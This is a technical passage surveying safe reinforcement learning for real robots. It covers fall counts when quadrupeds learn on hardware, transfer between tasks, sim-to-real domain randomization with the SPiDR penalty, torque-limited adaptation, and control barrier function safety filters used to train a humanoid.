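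The algorithm, Dreamer, learns a world model, a neural network that predicts what will follow an action. The policy then practises on thousands of predicted sequences, each 16 steps long, while the real robot keeps moving and supplying data. This is like training in a simulator, except that the robot builds the simulator from its own experience, so the predictions are of little use at first and the robot has to begin by making real mistakes. Standard soft actor-critic, which has no world model, learned to roll over in the same time but not to stand or walk.

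Here too the engineers supplied a joint controller, a protective shell and a filter that removed jerky commands to protect the motors. They also built quite detailed guidance into the reward, which had separate parts for being upright, for bringing the hips, shoulders and knees close to a standing pose, and for walking. Each part counted only once the robot had largely achieved the ones before it. A person moved the robot when it reached the edge of the training area. The evidence is also weaker than for *A Walk in the Park*, since the published learning curve for the quadruped comes from a single run.

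Wu and colleagues trained two robot arms in the same way to move objects between bins, using camera images. Training took 8 to 10 hours, and one arm began to improve only after about 2 hours. The engineers had restricted that arm as well, so it could move vertically only while holding an object. Wu and colleagues warn that many hours of learning on hardware cause wear that may require repairs.

### Counting the falls

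In *Gait in Eight*, Bohlinger, Kinzel and colleagues (2025) report the missing count of falls for a similar robot. They trained a 12-kilogram quadruped called HoneyBadger directly on hardware, mostly with CrossQ, another algorithm based on soft actor-critic. CrossQ needs only one update per action, so the robot could act 40 times a second. It learned to walk forward in 20,000 actions, or just over 8 minutes of movement.

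The team compared two designs. In one, the policy chose target angles for the joints, as in *A Walk in the Park*. In the other, engineers programmed a trot on the spot and the policy learned corrections to the position of each foot. These are the results on the real robot:

| Task | Method | Falls | Total time | Top speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward, office floor | Soft actor-critic, joint angles | 43 | 40 min | 0.013 m/s |
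| Forward, office floor | CrossQ, joint angles | 15 | 25 min | 0.85 m/s |
| Forward, office floor | CrossQ, built-in trot | 38 | 30 min | 0.30 m/s |
| Forward, cobblestones | CrossQ, joint angles | 19 | 19 min | 0.25 m/s |
| Forward, cobblestones | CrossQ, built-in trot | 39 | 17 min | 0.33 m/s |
| Any direction, cobblestones | CrossQ, joint angles | 6 | 25 min | Stood still |
| Any direction, cobblestones | CrossQ, built-in trot | 43 | 33 min | 0.25 m/s forward, 0.15 m/s sideways |

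The total time for the forward runs was two to five times the 8 minutes in the title, largely because people had to pick the robot up, turn it round and restart it when it came close to a joint limit. While learning to walk forward with CrossQ, the robot fell once every 13 to 33 seconds of movement. At that rate, the A1 would have fallen 30 to 80 times in its 17 minutes of data, but this is only a rough estimate because the robots and algorithms differ.

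The built-in trot gave the robot more prior knowledge but did not always reduce falls. In simulation, the robot with the trot never fell during training, while the robot without it fell several times. On hardware, the trot more than doubled the number of falls in both forward tasks. Bohlinger and colleagues explain that the trot kept bringing the joints close to their limits, which triggered a safety stop that often made the robot fall. The gait and the safety rule were each reasonable, but they worked badly together, and this problem did not appear in simulation.

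The trot did help with the harder task of walking in any direction. Without it, the robot learned to stand still, which explains why it fell only 6 times. A low number of falls is therefore evidence of safe learning only if the robot also learned the task.

A smaller and sturdier robot makes learning from scratch easier still. Lupu and colleagues taught their 1.2-kilogram robot to walk in about an hour with soft actor-critic, and with a version of SARSA, the much simpler algorithm used for the simulated LEO. They had designed the robot to withstand the wear that exploration causes, so it did start with some knowledge, built into its body rather than its software.

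### Transfer between tasks on a real robot

An early experiment supports the case for transfer more directly. In *Transfer Learning for Reinforcement Learning on a Physical Robot*, Barrett, Taylor and Stone (2010) had a Nao, a small humanoid robot, try to hit a ball as far as possible at an angle of 45 degrees with its right hand. The robot calculated its own reward from its camera images. They kept it seated to reduce the chance of damage.

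The robot learned an easier version first, in which it could move only its two shoulder joints. In the full task it could also move two elbow joints. It began the full task with the Q-values from the easy one and learned a correction to them:

$$Q(s,a)=Q_{\text{source}}\big(\chi_X(s),\chi_A(a)\big)+Q_{\text{target}}(s,a)$$

$Q_{\text{source}}$ contains the values from the easy task and stays fixed, while $Q_{\text{target}}$ is the correction. The researchers wrote the functions $\chi_X$ and $\chi_A$ by hand to match states and actions in the full task to those in the easy one. The elbow actions had no match, so they started with the average value of all actions in the easy task.

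On the real robot, transfer raised the reward over most of each run of 50 attempts, which took about 30 minutes. But Barrett and colleagues did only five runs per method, too few for a statistical conclusion. They repeated the comparison in a simulator with 50 runs of 1,000 attempts each. There the robot with transferred values was still ahead at the end, with 99% confidence.

These results measure what Barrett and colleagues call weak transfer, which leaves out the practice on the easy task. Under strong transfer, which counts that practice, the advantage on the real robot was smaller but still there. For safety, strong transfer is the fairer measure whenever the earlier practice took place on hardware, since 50 swings at an easy task can also wear or damage the arm.

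Practice in a simulator avoids that problem. Barrett and colleagues also transferred values from simulated versions of both tasks, and practice on the simulated full task gave the biggest improvement in the early attempts. However, their simulator didn't model collisions between parts of the robot's body, so the robot couldn't learn in simulation that its arm might hit its torso. The experiment measured reward, not collisions, so it shows that transfer speeds up learning but not that it prevents damage.

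Transferred knowledge can also disappear once real training begins. Robots that start with a policy from a simulator can enter what As and colleagues call a "downward spiral". Some of the simulator's Q-values are too high for the real robot, so the policy comes to favour actions that are worse than they appear. Those actions take the robot into situations it has rarely met, where its estimates are even less accurate. In more than 100 real training runs on an arm, a quadruped and a model race car, the researchers found that they could keep learning stable, mainly by keeping the simulated data in the training set and updating the policy less often than the Q-values. Pretraining alone therefore doesn't make later learning safe.

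### Which premise the quadruped weakens

*A Walk in the Park* weakens premise 3, that a robot learning from scratch needs too many trials. A policy with no previous training learned to walk in 20,000 actions rather than millions, and later work on other quadrupeds confirms this result. So the practical claim is false if it means that every robot has to practise in a simulator first. It looks much stronger if engineers' knowledge counts as transfer, because all of these robots learned with a joint controller and a carefully written reward, and the simulated A1 made no progress without limits on its joints.

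The result applies to small, sturdy robots that can fall without serious damage and that receive a useful reward at nearly every step. Premise 2 is also weak for such robots, because most of their mistakes do little damage and can be reversed. If LEO's gearboxes last five minutes, however, 17 minutes of learning would use up more than three sets. A full-size humanoid might not survive its first few falls.

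Faster learning helps least where people could get hurt. If each action has a one-in-a-million chance of injuring somebody, ten million actions would cause about ten injuries. Twenty thousand actions would carry a 2% chance of causing one, which is much better but still far too high for a 20-minute training session.

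## Training in simulation with a safety margin: SPiDR

Engineers can train a robot's policy in a simulator, where falls are harmless, and then load the finished policy onto the real machine. Roboticists call this zero-shot transfer if the policy gets no further training there. It keeps the clumsy early attempts out of the real world, but the safety of the first real attempt then depends on the simulator's accuracy.

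### The reality gap and domain randomization

The reality gap is the difference between how a simulator and the real robot behave. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, divides it into mismatches of observation, dynamics and execution. A walking robot might encounter glare on its camera (observation), a floor more slippery than the simulated one (dynamics) or a motor that responds late (execution). Varying the simulated colours and textures may help with the glare but does nothing about the floor or the motor.

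Suppose the simulated floor has a friction coefficient of 0.8 and the real one has 0.5. RL will find a gait that works at 0.8, perhaps one with long, hard pushes that make the robot's feet slip at 0.5. Measuring the real floor's friction helps only until the floor gets wet or dusty.

Domain randomization means training in many simulated worlds whose physical properties vary at random. Engineers choose which properties to vary, such as friction, mass and motor delay, and set a range for each. Friction might range from 0.4 to 1.0. The program draws a set of values for each of several thousand worlds, and one policy controls the robot in all of them. After each round, the learning algorithm adjusts the policy to raise its average reward across the worlds. Long, hard pushes now fail on all the slippery floors, so training favours a gait that works on most floors. If the real floor's friction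 is within the range, the gait should work there too.

Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey used the term "reality gap" in a paper title in 1995, and Sadeghi and Levine applied domain randomization to real-world navigation in 2017, according to *Dual Variational Autoencoders for Efficient Sim-to-Real Transfer in Low-Cost Robotic Navigation* (2026).

In the simplest version, the ranges stay fixed throughout training. Automatic domain randomization starts from measured real-world values and widens or narrows each range depending on how well the policy performs at its edges. Other versions use data from the real robot to correct the ranges, or mix real demonstrations into the training data (how far simulated data can replace real data is disputed). *Physical AI* points out that automatic adjustment affects only the properties somebody chose to vary, so it won't account for motor delay if nobody included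 it.

### Figure's walking robots

Figure, a company that builds humanoid robots, used domain randomization to train a walking controller announced in March 2025. *Natural Humanoid Walk Using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes thousands of simulated robots, each with different physical properties, that walked over varied terrain and had to cope with trips, slips and shoves. A few hours of computing provided years of simulated practice. The robots earned rewards for copying reference trajectories of human walking, following speed commands, saving power and withstanding pushes.

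Figure's engineers put the policy on the real robots without further training. A conventional feedback loop, running about a thousand times a second, corrects the motor torques to compensate for errors in the simulated motors. The engineers therefore supplied three kinds of knowledge before the robots took their first real step: simulated practice, examples of human gait and a torque controller.

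The company Figure presents a video of ten robots walking with the same neural network and no adjustments for individual machines. This is reasonable evidence that the policy can handle the differences between robots of one model, but it is weak evidence of safety. Figure does not report the number of falls, attempts or hours walked, and it chose what to film. It also acknowledges that a policy trained in simulation is guaranteed to work only on the simulated robots.

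### Why randomization alone can be unsafe

The obvious way to add safety is to put a budget on the average cost across the simulated worlds:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\left[J_{\xi}(\pi)\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\left[C_{\xi}(\pi)\right]\le d$$

Here $\xi$ is one set of physical properties, $J_\xi(\pi)$ and $C_\xi(\pi)$ are the expected return and expected cost of policy $\pi$ under those properties, and $d$ is the safety budget.

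Suppose a policy has cost 0 in 90% of the simulated worlds and cost 20 in the other 10%, which have slippery floors. Its average cost is 2, well within a budget of 5. But if the real floor is slippery, the cost will be about 20 on every attempt, four times the budget, because the floor stays the same.

Averaging isn't the only problem. As, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, construct a case in which every simulator is nearly right and the policy still exceeds the budget. A robot chooses once between actions A and B and then stays for good in one of two places. One place brings 1 point of reward and 1 point of cost at every step, and the other brings neither. These numbers are one instance of their general case:

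| | Chance of the costly place | Expected cost with $\gamma=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|
| A in simulation | 0.55 | 4.95 |
| B in simulation | 0.50 | 4.50 |
| A in reality | 0.60 | 5.40 |
| B in reality | 0.55 | 4.95 |

With a budget of 4.95, both actions are allowed in simulation, and training leads to A because it earns more reward. In reality, A exceeds the budget and B does not. The simulators were wrong by only 0.05, and a smaller error can cause the same problem. This happens because reward and cost often rise together, so the policy with the highest reward tends to use the whole budget in simulation, which leaves no margin for simulator error.

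Widening the ranges doesn't necessarily help. As and colleagues trained a simulated race car with a throttle setting that varied between 0.4 and 0.6, then widened the range in stages to between 0.1 and 0.9. The policies still exceeded the budget in a more realistic simulator. The researchers conclude that wider ranges may improve safety on some problems, but a robot that must be safe also needs a margin.

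### A bound on the real cost

SPiDR (short for "Sim-to-real via Pessimistic Domain Randomization") adds that margin. It is based on an upper bound for the cost on the real robot:

$$C_{\text{real}}(\pi)\ \le\ \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\left[C_{\xi}(\pi)\right]+\frac{\gamma L_C}{1-\gamma}\ \mathbb{E}_{\xi,s,a}\left[D(\hat p_{\xi},p^{*})(s,a)\right]$$

The first term is the average cost in simulation, and the second allows for model mismatch. $D(\hat p_\xi,p^*)(s,a)$ is the distance between the next state that simulator $\xi$ predicts and the real robot's next state after action $a$ in state $s$. (Both can be random, so As and colleagues use the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance the predicted outcomes must move to match the real ones.) The average runs over the states and actions that the policy meets in simulation. $L_C$ is the most that the expected future cost can change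 per unit of distance between two states.

At each step, the proof compares the next state in the simulator with the next state in reality. These states are $D$ apart, so the future costs from them differ by at most $L_C D$. The discounted sum of these differences over all later steps gives the factor $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$.

That factor is 99 when $\gamma=0.99$. If the simulators are wrong by one millimetre per step on average, and one metre of displacement can add at most 10 to the future cost, the second term is $99\times10\times0.001$, or about 1. With a budget of 5, the policy would have to keep its simulated cost below about 4. If the error were one centimetre, the second term would be about 10, twice the budget.

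### From unknown mismatch to measurable disagreement

Nobody can calculate the second term before the robot has run, because it contains the real robot's behaviour $p^*$. As and colleagues replace it with something that a program can measure entirely in simulation. They give the same state and action to $n$ simulators with different physical properties and measure how much the predicted next states vary:

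$$v(s,a)=\sum_{j}\operatorname{Var}\left(s_{1,j},\dots,s_{n,j}\right),\qquad \tilde c(s,a)=c(s,a)+\lambda\,v(s,a)$$

Here $s_{i,j}$ is the $j$-th component of the state that simulator $i$ predicts, such as a position or a speed. The penalised cost $\tilde c$ is the ordinary cost plus $\lambda v$, where $v$ is the disagreement and $\lambda$ is its weight.

Suppose four simulators predict that an action will take a robot to 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.4 metres along a track. The mean is 1.1 and the squared deviations are 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.09, so the population variance is 0.03. With a weight of 50 on the variance, this action adds 1.5 to the cost even if nothing unsafe happens in any of the simulators. Ignoring discounting, a policy with a budget of 5 could take at most three such steps.

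If the last simulator predicted 1.04 instead, the variance would be 0.0003 and the penalty 0.015. A disagreement one tenth as large makes the penalty one hundredth as large, so the penalty mainly affects actions whose results depend heavily on properties the engineers are unsure of.

Those actions are often risky anyway. In a simulation of a cart balancing a pole, disagreement generally grew with the force of the push and peaked when the pole was nearly upright, where a small error decides which way it falls. On a simulated quadruped, disagreement peaked when the robot stumbled or flipped over.

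### The algorithm

SPiDR changes only how the program records cost during training:

1. The program draws a set of physical properties for each training world, and $n$ more sets for a comparison group.
2. In each world, the policy picks an action and the simulator moves the robot to its next state.
3. The comparison simulators start from the same state and predict the result of the same action. The program computes $v$ from these predictions and then discards them.
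4. The program stores the reward together with the penalised cost.
5. A standard algorithm for constrained problems updates the policy so that the average penalised cost stays within the budget.

Steps 3 and 4 are new, and the rest is ordinary domain randomization with a cost budget. For step 5, As and colleagues often used CRPO, which checks the estimated cost before each update. The update lowers the cost if it is over budget and raises the reward otherwise.

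In three simulated walking tasks, eight comparison simulators were enough to keep unsafe behavior within the allowed limit, and even 32 made training only slightly longer. By contrast, many other methods for handling an inaccurate simulator search for the worst case at every stage of training, which requires engineers to rebuild their training programs.

### Two robots

As and colleagues tested SPiDR on two real robots, using policies trained only in simulation. The Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot, had to follow commands to walk forwards, walk sideways and turn. The cost was 1 at each time step when any joint was in the outermost 25% of its range, because large joint movements can make the legs hit each other, which can lead to a fall or serious damage. They ran each policy ten times with the same sequence of commands.

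Policies trained with ordinary domain randomization stayed within the budget in simulation but exceeded it by a wide margin on the real Go1, while SPiDR's policies stayed within it both in simulation and on the robot. The reward fell by a similar amount for both methods between simulation and reality, so the added caution did not noticeably harm the walking. With a different learning algorithm, As and colleagues obtained the same safety result.

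The two methods look about equal on the Go1 if only their rewards are compared. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) warns about this kind of result, in which a policy can still succeed at its task on the real robot while relying on a safety assumption that no longer holds there. One of its examples is a robot that still places objects accurately but exceeds its force limits.

The Go1 experiment also included RAMU, a method that prepares for simulator error by giving extra weight to bad outcomes. RAMU's policies followed the commands in 12% of trials and fell in the rest, while SPiDR's completed every trial without a fall. But RAMU trained in a single simulator with no randomization, which As and colleagues think is the main reason it failed. The difference may therefore be due more to randomization than to SPiDR's penalty.

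The second robot was a remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles or leaving a rectangular arena. The cost of touching an obstacle was the car's kinetic energy, so faster collisions counted for more. In five trials per policy, SPiDR stayed within the cost budget, while ordinary randomization exceeded it. SPiDR also earned more reward, because the other policies often overshot the goal and SPiDR avoided this by driving more slowly.

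The team also tried adding a simpler margin on the car by lowering the budget during simulated training. Budgets of 7.5 and 0 both reduced the real cost, but not enough. With a budget of 0, the training algorithm found no policy that met it. A lower budget also adds the same caution everywhere, even in states where the simulator is accurate, whereas SPiDR's penalty depends on the state and action.

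Five or ten trials per policy can reveal differences as large as these, but they can't rule out a rare accident. A policy with a 5% chance of falling in each trial would still get through ten trials without a fall 60% of the time.

### What the guarantee depends on

As and colleagues prove that if the penalty is at least as large as the true mismatch term for every state and action, any policy that meets the budget in penalised simulation also meets it on the real robot. The proof is sound, but its condition is hard to check. They link the mismatch to disagreement with a second result, which holds with a chosen probability:

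$$\max_{\xi}D(\hat p_{\xi},p^{*})(s,a)\ \le\ k_1\,v(s,a)+k_2\,\varepsilon+r_n$$

Here $\varepsilon$ limits how far the real robot, or any one simulator, may differ from the whole family of randomized simulators. The factors $k_1$ and $k_2$ are constants or nearly so, and $r_n$ is a sampling error that shrinks as the number of comparison simulators grows. Only the first term on the right contains the disagreement, so the weight $\lambda$ must be large enough for $\lambda v$ to cover the other terms too. The proof also assumes that the predictions always differ by some minimum amount, because squaring makes small disagreements almost vanish.

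In practice, As and colleagues did not calculate $\lambda$ from these constants. They measured the typical size of $v$ in simulation and picked weights that made the penalty about as large as the ordinary cost. They then tried the resulting policies on the real robot, starting with the largest weight and lowering it until the real cost came close to the budget. On the race car they tested weights of 45, 55, 60 and 65, and 45 was enough. This procedure approaches the budget from the safe side only if the engineers choose a large enough weight for the first run. Ray and colleagues raised this difficulty about penalty weights in general.

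The real robot's dynamics must also be close to the simulated ones. If the simulated friction ranges from 0.4 to 1.0 and the real floor's friction is 0.2, the robot may slide to a place that none of the simulators predict. The distance that $\varepsilon$ bounds can then be infinite, in which case the result no longer applies.

A third condition is that some policy must meet the budget with the penalty included. If the simulators disagree strongly about everything the robot could do, even its most careful behaviour will exceed the budget. The remedies are to improve the simulator or to collect data on the real robot, which zero-shot transfer was supposed to avoid. Even when a policy meets the budget, the robot may avoid safe, rewarding states only because the simulators disagree about them.

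The most serious weakness is that the simulators can all agree and still be wrong. Suppose a power cable holds the real robot back, but none of the four simulators includes a cable. They all predict 1.0 metres, while the real robot stops at 0.6. The variance is 0, so the penalty is 0 whatever its weight, and adding more simulators that leave out the cable doesn't help.

One experiment suggests that SPiDR can still cope with some effects missing from its training simulators. In a simulated test of the race car, all the training simulators left out the forces between tyres and ground, while the test simulator included them. SPiDR was the only method that stayed within budget, probably because the training simulators' predictions differed most for fast driving, when tyre forces also matter most. This was partly luck, because SPiDR would not penalize an omitted effect that occurs in slow, predictable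 motion. In five other simulated tasks with deliberate mismatches, SPiDR also met the budget, and ordinary randomization exceeded it every time.

Even if every condition holds, the guarantee limits only the expected cost, which is Level I on Brunke and colleagues' scale. It also covers only what the cost function measures, which for the Go1 is joint angles and not collisions with people.

### Testing the policy before it runs

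Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, object that SPiDR's guarantee applies to the training procedure and not to the specific policy being installed. They propose a test that uses records of an older, safe policy already running on the real system. The test weights each recorded action by the probability that the new policy would choose it, divided by the probability that the old one would. If the old policy turned left half the time and the new one would do so three quarters of the time, a left turn counts 1.5 times and a right turn 0.5 times. It then multiplies the weights over each attempt and uses the weighted costs to estimate the new policy's cost before that policy runs on the real system.

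The engineers install the new policy only if an upper confidence limit on that estimate is within the budget. The method divides a total allowed chance of error among the tests so that the total covers an unlimited number of updates. With a total of 5%, the simplest version allots 2.5% to the first test, 0.83% to the second and 0.42% to the third, and the sum never exceeds 5%.

An inaccurate simulator can't make this test unsafe, but it can increase the amount of data the test needs. The two policies have to be similar, because just 20 left turns in a row would have a weight of more than 3,000. A safe policy must also be running before the first test, so the method can't replace SPiDR on a new robot, but it could check the next policy that SPiDR produces.

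### Limiting torque while the robot adapts

If a policy trained in simulation works badly on the real robot, more training on the hardware can improve it but risks accidents. Held, McCarthy and colleagues (2017), in *Probabilistically Safe Policy Transfer*, accept that the robot will make mistakes during this stage and try to make them less harmful. The robot's motors are limited to low torque at first, and a program raises the limit as its behaviour becomes safer.

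Their rule comes from a simple bound. Damage can happen only when the robot is in an unsafe state, so the expected damage is at most the probability of being in one, $p_u$, times the worst damage possible there. They assume that the worst damage is proportional to the torque limit $T_{\lim}$, and choose the units so that the two are equal. The expected damage then stays below a limit $D_{\text{safe}}$ if

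$$p_u\,T_{\lim}\le D_{\text{safe}}$$

After each batch of attempts, the program measures $p_u$ and predicts how much it could rise in the next batch by adding two amounts. The first is the probability that the policy output a torque above the old limit, since a higher limit would allow those actions. The second is an estimate of how far the latest update may have changed the policy's actions. Both amounts assume that every changed action will be unsafe. Suppose the robot was in an unsafe state 10% of the time, and the two amounts are 2% and 13%. The prediction is then 25%, so with $D_{\text{safe}}=0.5$ the torque limit may be at most 2 newton-metres. The program lowers the limit again if the robot's behaviour gets worse.

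Held and colleagues trained a PR2, a two-armed research robot, in simulation to swirl a cup in a circle without tilting it. They first transferred the policy to a second simulated robot whose parts were 10 to 100 times lighter. With a fixed limit of 3 newton-metres, the expected damage was high in early attempts. With the adaptive limit, which started at 0.1 newton-metres, the expected damage stayed below $D_{\text{safe}}$. Leaving out either of the two predictions led to violations. The limit could rise by at most 5% per batch, so going from 0.1 to 3 newton-metres would take at least 70 batches.

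On the real PR2, the researchers filled the cup with almonds and counted how many fell out in 10,000 time steps, or about eight minutes. Over five repetitions, the robot spilled an average of 7.8 almonds with the adaptive limit and 18.2 with no torque limits. Few papers in this field measure harm directly on hardware, as this one does, though the harm was mild.

The method is meant to start with a torque limit below $D_{\text{safe}}$, so that the rule holds even if the robot is always in an unsafe state. But the real robot's joints had much more friction than the simulated ones, so the team had to start with a limit of 1.8 newton-metres and set $D_{\text{safe}}$ to 1.3. At that limit, the rule holds only if the robot is in an unsafe state at most 72% of the time. The measured values still stayed under the limit in all three runs.

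The central assumption is that less torque means less damage. This is reasonable for an arm holding a cup, but wrong for a walking robot, which needs torque to stay upright, and for an arm that would drop a heavy load if its torque were reduced.

### Continual adaptation

Training under wide randomization prepares a robot for some of the wear and other changes that occur after deployment, but makes it less efficient because the policy never adjusts to the actual conditions. In *Safe Continual Domain Adaptation after Sim2Real Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Josifovski, Gu and colleagues (2025) start with a policy trained this way and let it keep learning on the real robot, with two restraints.

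The learning algorithm has a cost budget. If the cost is clearly above the budget, updates only reduce cost, and if it is clearly below, they only raise reward. Near the budget, the algorithm combines both kinds of update and removes the parts of each that would work against the other.

The other restraint keeps the policy close to the one from simulation, where it matters most:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}(\theta)+\frac{\kappa}{2}\sum_i F_i\left(\theta_i-\theta_i^{\text{sim}}\right)^2$$

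Here, $\mathcal{L}$ is the quantity that training minimises, $\theta_i$ is one number inside the neural network, $\theta_i^{\text{sim}}$ is its value after simulated training, and $F_i$ measures how strongly the policy's actions in simulation depend on it. With $\kappa=1$, moving $\theta_i$ by 0.1 from $\theta_i^{\text{sim}}$ adds 0.05 to $\mathcal{L}$ if $F_i$ is 10, but only 0.0005 if $F_i$ is 0.1. The policy can therefore adapt mainly by changing the numbers that had little effect on its actions in simulation.

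Josifovski and colleagues tested this on a KUKA industrial arm that used two joints to reach four targets. An attempt ended with a cost if a joint reached a preset rotation limit. The arm practised on one target at a time, with 100 attempts of up to 10 seconds for each, or at most 67 minutes in all. They compared five strategies:

| Strategy | Trained on the real arm for | Kept close to the old policy | Result |
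|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | No further training | – | Reached the joint limits at some targets |
| Domain adaptation | Reward | No | More reward on the current target, but overshot into the limits |
| Continual adaptation | Reward | Yes | The same problem |
| Safe adaptation | Reward and cost | No | Less cost on the current target, but did worse on the others |
| Safe continual adaptation | Reward and cost | Yes | Adapted more slowly, but beat zero-shot over all four targets |

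The strategies that trained only for reward made the arm faster and less safe, and its safety did not recover during the experiment. Staying close to the old policy did not prevent this, but the cost budget did, partly by making the arm slow down near a target or keep away from a target close to a joint limit.

In a harder task, the arm used all seven joints to position a gripper around a 5-centimetre box on a stand. After 100 practice attempts on the real arm, the rate of successful grasps rose from 20% to 60%, and the average collision cost fell to zero. These figures come from only five training runs. They also exclude collisions during practice, so they are stronger evidence that the final policy was safer than that the arm learned safely.

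During practice, the arm's protection came largely from limits set by its engineers, who capped its speed at 20 degrees per second in the reaching task and placed the joint limits 10 degrees before the mechanical stops for grasping. The learning method doesn't guarantee that each new policy is safe to run, which is what fine-tuning with a guarantee tries to provide. It also assumes that every change in the real robot stays within the ranges used in simulation. Josifovski and colleagues acknowledge that the system can't yet detect changes beyond those ranges, so a badly worn joint could take the arm outside the conditions it was trained for without any warning to the operator.

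## Safety rules from engineers' models: a humanoid trained with a safety filter

Engineers can also write their knowledge of physics into a rule that limits a robot's commands. For example, a robot's distance from a wall and its ability to brake determine how fast it can safely approach, so engineers can calculate that limit without any crashes, even simulated ones. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning in Motion Planning*, Singh, Barto and colleagues (1993) used such knowledge to choose the actions from which a learner built its policy. This reduced failures during exploration but could rule out the best solution.

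### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function is a quantity $h$ that is non-negative when the robot is safe and negative when it isn't. The safety rule is that $h$ may fall no faster than a set multiple of itself:

$$\dot h\ \ge\ -\alpha h$$

Here $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes, and $\alpha$ is a positive number the engineers choose. The robot may approach danger quickly while $h$ is large, but it has to slow down as $h$ shrinks. With $\alpha=2$ per second, at least 13.5% of the starting value of $h$ must remain after one second and 1.8% after two, so $h$ can approach zero but never drop below it. Many later papers cite *Control Barrier Functions* (2019) for this theory.

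A safety filter enforces the rule by making the smallest change to the policy's proposed action that satisfies it. For a robot whose action is a velocity $v$, the filter computes

$$v^{\text{safe}}=\arg\min_{v}\ \|v-v^{\text{policy}}\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \nabla h^{\top}v\ \ge\ -\alpha h$$

The vector $\nabla h$ points in the direction in which $h$ grows fastest, so $\nabla h^{\top}v$ is the rate at which $h$ changes when the robot moves at velocity $v$. If the proposed velocity already satisfies the rule, the filter does not change it.

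Suppose a robot is 0.5 metres from a wall and must stay at least 0.1 metres away. Then $h$ is the distance minus 0.1, or 0.4. With $\alpha=2$ per second, the robot may approach at up to $2\times0.4=0.8$ metres per second, so if the policy outputs 1.2, the filter reduces it to 0.8. At 0.2 metres from the wall the limit is 0.2 metres per second, and at 0.1 metres it is zero. The filter doesn't change any movement along the wall or away from it.

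This calculation assumes that the robot can brake as hard as the rule requires. At 0.8 metres per second, the robot in the example has to start braking at 1.6 metres per second squared, which it might not manage on a slippery floor. *Safe Execution of RL Policies Via Acceleration-Based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement* (2026) applies the rule to accelerations instead of velocities, for policies that set motor torques. Its filter enforces the limits as long as some torque satisfies all of them.

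The filter must also act often enough. If it checked the robot only once a second, the robot would travel 0.8 metres before the next check and hit the wall. At 100 checks a second, the robot travels only 8 millimetres between checks.

Sensor errors are harder to deal with. If the sensor reads 0.1 metres too far, the filter calculates correctly but from the wrong distance. At a true distance of 0.5 metres, it allows 1.0 metre per second instead of 0.8. It stops the robot only when the reading falls to 0.1 metres, and by then the robot is touching the wall.

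*Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2020) addresses sensor error by choosing an action that is safe for every state consistent with the sensor reading. If the sensor reads 0.5 metres and may be wrong by 0.1, the filter has to use 0.4, which lowers the speed limit to 0.6 metres per second. The robot now stops 0.2 metres from the wall even when the sensor is accurate, and it still isn't safe if the error is larger than the engineers allowed for. Cosner, Singletary and colleagues tested this approach in *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2021) on a Segway that estimated its state with a stereo camera.

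### Training with the filter

Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, used a filter of this kind to train a Unitree G1 humanoid, entirely in simulation, to avoid obstacles and climb stairs. At each step, the policy proposes an action, the filter corrects it if necessary, and the simulator carries out the result. The simulator advances in steps of 0.005 seconds, and the researchers prove that the error from using discrete steps approaches zero as the steps get shorter.

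The filter alone gives the policy little reason to become careful, because it prevents the crash whatever the policy proposes. The researchers therefore added a reward term that is zero when the proposed action is safe and negative otherwise:

$$r_{\text{cbf}}=\min\left(\nabla h^{\top}v^{\text{policy}}+\alpha h,\ 0\right)+\left(e^{-\|v^{\text{policy}}-v^{\text{safe}}\|^2/\sigma^2}-1\right)$$

The first part measures how far the proposal breaks the rule, and the second measures how much the filter changed it. If the robot proposes 1.2 metres per second when the limit is 0.8, the first part is −0.4. With $\sigma=0.5$, the second is about −0.47, so the total is about −0.87. The policy loses these points even though the filter kept the robot's speed at 0.8.

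To find out which ingredient mattered, the researchers trained a much simpler simulated robot, a point that had to reach a goal on a flat area without hitting obstacles or walls. There they multiplied the extra term by 100, so the proposal of 1.2 would cost 87 points, while moving towards the goal at full speed earned 20 points a step. These are the shares of 1,000 random test environments in which the point reached its goal:

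| Training | Filter on during the test | Filter off during the test |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and extra reward term | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Extra reward term only | – | 91.9% |
| Neither | – | 51.4% |

When the filter was removed, the policy trained with the filter alone did worse than a policy trained without one. It had learned to head for the goal and rely on the filter to avoid obstacles.

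The extra reward term seems to account for most of the safety that remains once the filter is off. Adding the filter during training raised success from 91.9% to 92.7%, a difference that could easily be chance in 1,000 tests. The filter's benefit was clearer when the researchers added random disturbances to the robot's motion. Without a filter in the test, policies trained with both the reward term and the filter then succeeded 91.7% of the time, compared with 87.6% for the reward term alone. Policies trained with the filter also learned faster and avoided collisions during training, although this matters less in simulation, where collisions do no harm.

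*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* similarly found that, in G1 training tasks, a standard learning algorithm with a penalty for unsafe behaviour was about as safe as the paper's new method and performed about as well, provided that engineers chose the penalty weight well. Engineers face the same difficulty in choosing the weight of the extra term in CBF-RL.

### Obstacles and stairs on the real G1

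The G1's policy sets target angles for 12 leg joints 50 times a second. A barrier function covering all 12 would be very hard to write, so Yang, Werner and colleagues used simple geometry. For obstacles, $h$ is the gap between the robot and the nearest obstacle, with both treated as circles seen from above. For stairs, $h$ is the horizontal distance from the swinging foot to the front of the next step, so the foot has to slow down before its toe hits the riser. These rules limit how the body or foot moves, and the policy has to learn which joint movements keep it within those limits. The rules don't cover balance, so a fall in open space wouldn't violate either rule.

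The researchers varied the simulated robots' physical properties, then ran the trained policies on the G1 without a filter or further training. On an obstacle course, the robot located obstacles with a depth camera and avoided them even when its speed commands would have driven it into them. It then climbed 14-centimetre steps made from wooden pallets and, outdoors, concrete steps 14 and 15 centimetres high.

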